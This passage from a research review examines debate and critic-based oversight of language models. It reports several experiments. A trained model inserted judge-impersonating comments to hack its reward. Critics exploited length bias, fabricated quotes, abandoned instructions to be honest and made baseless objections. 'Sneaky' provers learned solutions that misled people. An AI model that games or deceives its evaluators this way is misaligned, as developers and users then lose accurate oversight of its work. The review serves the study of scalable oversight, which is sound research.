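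The strong model's program first tested whether such a tree could exist by rejecting any total *s* smaller than *n*, but it should have rejected any *s* smaller than 2*n* − 1. The total is smallest when every other point hangs directly from the root, because the root's subtree then has *n* points and each of the other *n* − 1 subtrees has one. With three points, for example, no tree can have a total below 5, but the program would try to build one with a total of 3.

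Elasky and colleagues report that the judge accepted this program when working without a critic. The judge checked the examples supplied with the problem, added a trivial case of its own and drew up a neat table of checks, none of which exposed the error. In the run with a critic, the critic pointed out the minimum and gave the case of three points and a total of 3. The judge then worked out the minimum for itself, traced the program on that input and rejected the program.

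The judge had to check only one formula and one input, and this would have been true even if the program had been ten times as long. In theory, debate achieves the same thing when the opponent can find the error. But the programs were short and a machine could test them, so the experiment doesn't show whether critics can find such cases in large pieces of work. Some faults also can't be demonstrated briefly, as with the scattered clues to the activists' age.

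Another difficulty arose in mathematics, where the models in trial debates often reached the right final answer through steps that made no sense. The judge had to rule only on the final answer, so a critic could refute a step without giving the judge a reason to reject the answer.

Further argument added little once the judge had seen the critique. In the three pairings with large gains, judges gave the same verdict after one critique as after a full debate 94% to 99% of the time. Elasky and colleagues therefore suggest using a single critique, at least when nobody is training the models on the result.

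### Checking the critic or copying it

Elasky and colleagues give two conditions for debate to help. The critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge who sees the answer alone. It isn't enough for the strong model to be better at checking answers than at producing them, since that was true in every pairing, including those where debate failed. The judge must also treat the critic's statement as something to verify.

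A judge failed to do this on another programming problem, where the strong model's program gave a wrong result when *n* was zero. The critic identified that case. The judge then wrote a table in which the program handled zero separately, although no line of the program did so, and dismissed the objection with high confidence.

To see how common this was, Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict. In the pairings with large gains, judges checked for themselves at least 78% of the time in every condition. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic but in only 16% to 31% with one, and the small Qwen judge showed a similar drop. Having a critic seems to have led these two judges to check less.

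The June version of the post, however, suggests that even the successful judges were probably "just rubber stamping" the critic much of the time. In the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall, the share of cases it correctly picks out, fell from 0.875 when the critic was right to 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some drop is to be expected, because questions the critic gets wrong are likely to be hard. But in the pairings with large gains, the judge's macro-F1 also came within 3 points of the critic's, as it would if the judge adopted the critic's opinion. The high rates of checking don't rule this out, because they cover only correct verdicts. In some cases the judges may also have only appeared to check, as Zhou's judge did.

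If the judges were mostly copying the critic, a developer could skip them and use the critic's verdict as the reward. The judge is worth keeping mainly as protection against a critic that argues dishonestly. These critics had no incentive to do so, because their reward didn't depend on the judge's verdict. The results support the limits claim, because judges with better help made fewer mistakes, but they don't test how a critic behaves when the incentive claim applies to it too.

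### Rewarding the critic

Irving and colleagues originally proposed training both sides, with each gaining what the other loses. Early attempts to train debaters didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first success, on the QuALITY stories. The debaters had to defend assigned answers, so the experiment couldn't show whether training with an opponent improves a model's own answers.

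Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied that question without training. It had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each of 28 questions and 50 critiques of each solution, then selected those that did best with a weaker judge. On programming problems, choosing the solutions the judge rated highest lowered their accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect. Choosing the most damaging critiques as well made no measurable difference, although with so few questions a small one could easily have gone undetected.

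Training can produce behaviour that selection would never find. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a model comparable to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both as the expert, which solved competition-style mathematics problems, and as the critic. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about 67% of the test problems. The model started slightly below that level and soon overtook it. The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution. If six favoured the solution, the expert received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

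Without a critic, accuracy on the test problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined while the reward kept rising. The model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's written reasoning shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that. A model rewarded according to the known answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The gain of two percentage points is small, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical method overstates its certainty. They consider the lack of a decline more important. A developer without known answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, and so can't tell when to stop training.

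Some of this stability may come from gentler training. For debate, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model, to a quarter, and used only half of each batch to teach the model to solve problems. Gao and his co-authors found that the harm from a flawed reward depends on how far a model has moved from its starting point, so a slower run should deteriorate later anyway. Comparing the two methods at the same distance would be more informative than comparing them at the same number of steps. But slower training wouldn't obviously explain the higher peak.

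### Critics that learned to persuade

Debate worked only after Kenton and colleagues limited how much the critic could write. In early runs, it wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards length. They prevented this by setting a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words and penalising the critic for exceeding it. They think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless something restricts them.

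The 150-word limit may prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error. This might matter more in longer work, because a critic who objects that chapter two conflicts with chapter twenty may have to describe both, which takes more words than objecting to one line of a solution.

The critic's instructions were to put the truth first and to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely conceded and behaved just like a critic instructed to attack. This directly supports the incentive claim, because a reward for winning the verdict overrode an explicit instruction to be honest.

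Training also changed behavior in the opposite direction, with a better result. When Kenton and colleagues told some models to give wrong final answers, the models learned during training to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, presumably because that was the easier way to win approval. This supports the small-task claim for problems of this kind, at least until the model finds ways to fool the judge.

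Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. The critic then learned to make up quotes from the solution or falsely accuse the expert of misreading the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. Allowing the expert to reply nearly restored the accuracy achieved with the stronger judge. Replies had added nothing in the experiments of Elasky and colleagues, where no critic had learned to exploit a judge, so they may be useful mainly when a critic has learned to do this.

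At about the same time, another group trained a Qwen model on easier competition problems, with worse results for the judge. The model's solutions became more accurate, but its critic learned to make harsh, baseless objections, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In one version, the critic first called a solution correct, then condemned it in the final turn, when the expert could no longer answer. According to Kenton and colleagues, the model could already solve most of the problems before training. This may have left its critic few real errors to report.

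The solutions were able to improve even as the judge got worse because training depends on which solutions score higher than others. A judge that has become far too harsh can still provide a useful training signal if it is a little less harsh on the good solutions.

A critic that knows the right answer can also struggle to convince the judge of it. When Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic for classifying solutions correctly, it learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded it for leading the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge's verdicts were too erratic or too hard to change. Either way, the judge benefited little from a critic with the necessary ability, so supplying information doesn't by itself make up for a lack of understanding.

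It is unclear whether the critic needs training. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that a critic kept fixed during training worked no better than no critic. Arcadia Alignment got nearly all of the benefit from a fixed critic, but it only selected among finished solutions. A model in training has time to discover what a fixed critic overlooks, which could explain the difference.

Two other attempts to help the judge failed. When Kenton and colleagues had the model write its solution in short numbered steps, so the judge could check them one by one, accuracy peaked lower and then fell rapidly. They suspect that the format distracted the model from the mathematics. Unlike in factored evaluation, one judge still read every step, but the result shows that breaking up a solution doesn't always help. They also let the judge compare two solutions instead of assessing one, which is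 the kind of comparison reward models usually learn from. The model learned to exploit this even faster, because the judge often preferred a solution for reasons unrelated to correctness.

Each of these problems has a single final answer that a program can compare with the right one, and the judge could read each solution in full. The experiments test the claims about incentives and limits on short work, but they don't show whether a critic helps more or less as the work gets larger.

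### Answers that a weaker checker can follow

Developers can also reward experts for work that is easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this with grade-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They had found that training a model only to get the right answer could make its solutions harder to follow. So they used the known answers to train a small model to recognise correct solutions, and rewarded a larger model for correct solutions that the small one accepted. In alternate rounds, the larger model played a "sneaky" role and was rewarded for wrong solutions that the small one accepted. The small model was then trained on these attempts to fool it.

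During training, the small model became harder to fool. People under time pressure also judged the solutions written to help it more accurately, which supports the limits claim because the work was of the same kind but clearer. But people became worse at judging the sneaky solutions. The model that wrote them was never trained on human verdicts, yet what it learned about deceiving a small AI judge also worked on people.

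Unlike the judges in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the small model kept learning, and it needed known answers to learn from. In fields without a ground truth, a developer would have to train for clarity on problems with known answers and hope that the habit carries over. The sneaky solutions suggest that a habit of misleading people could carry over too.
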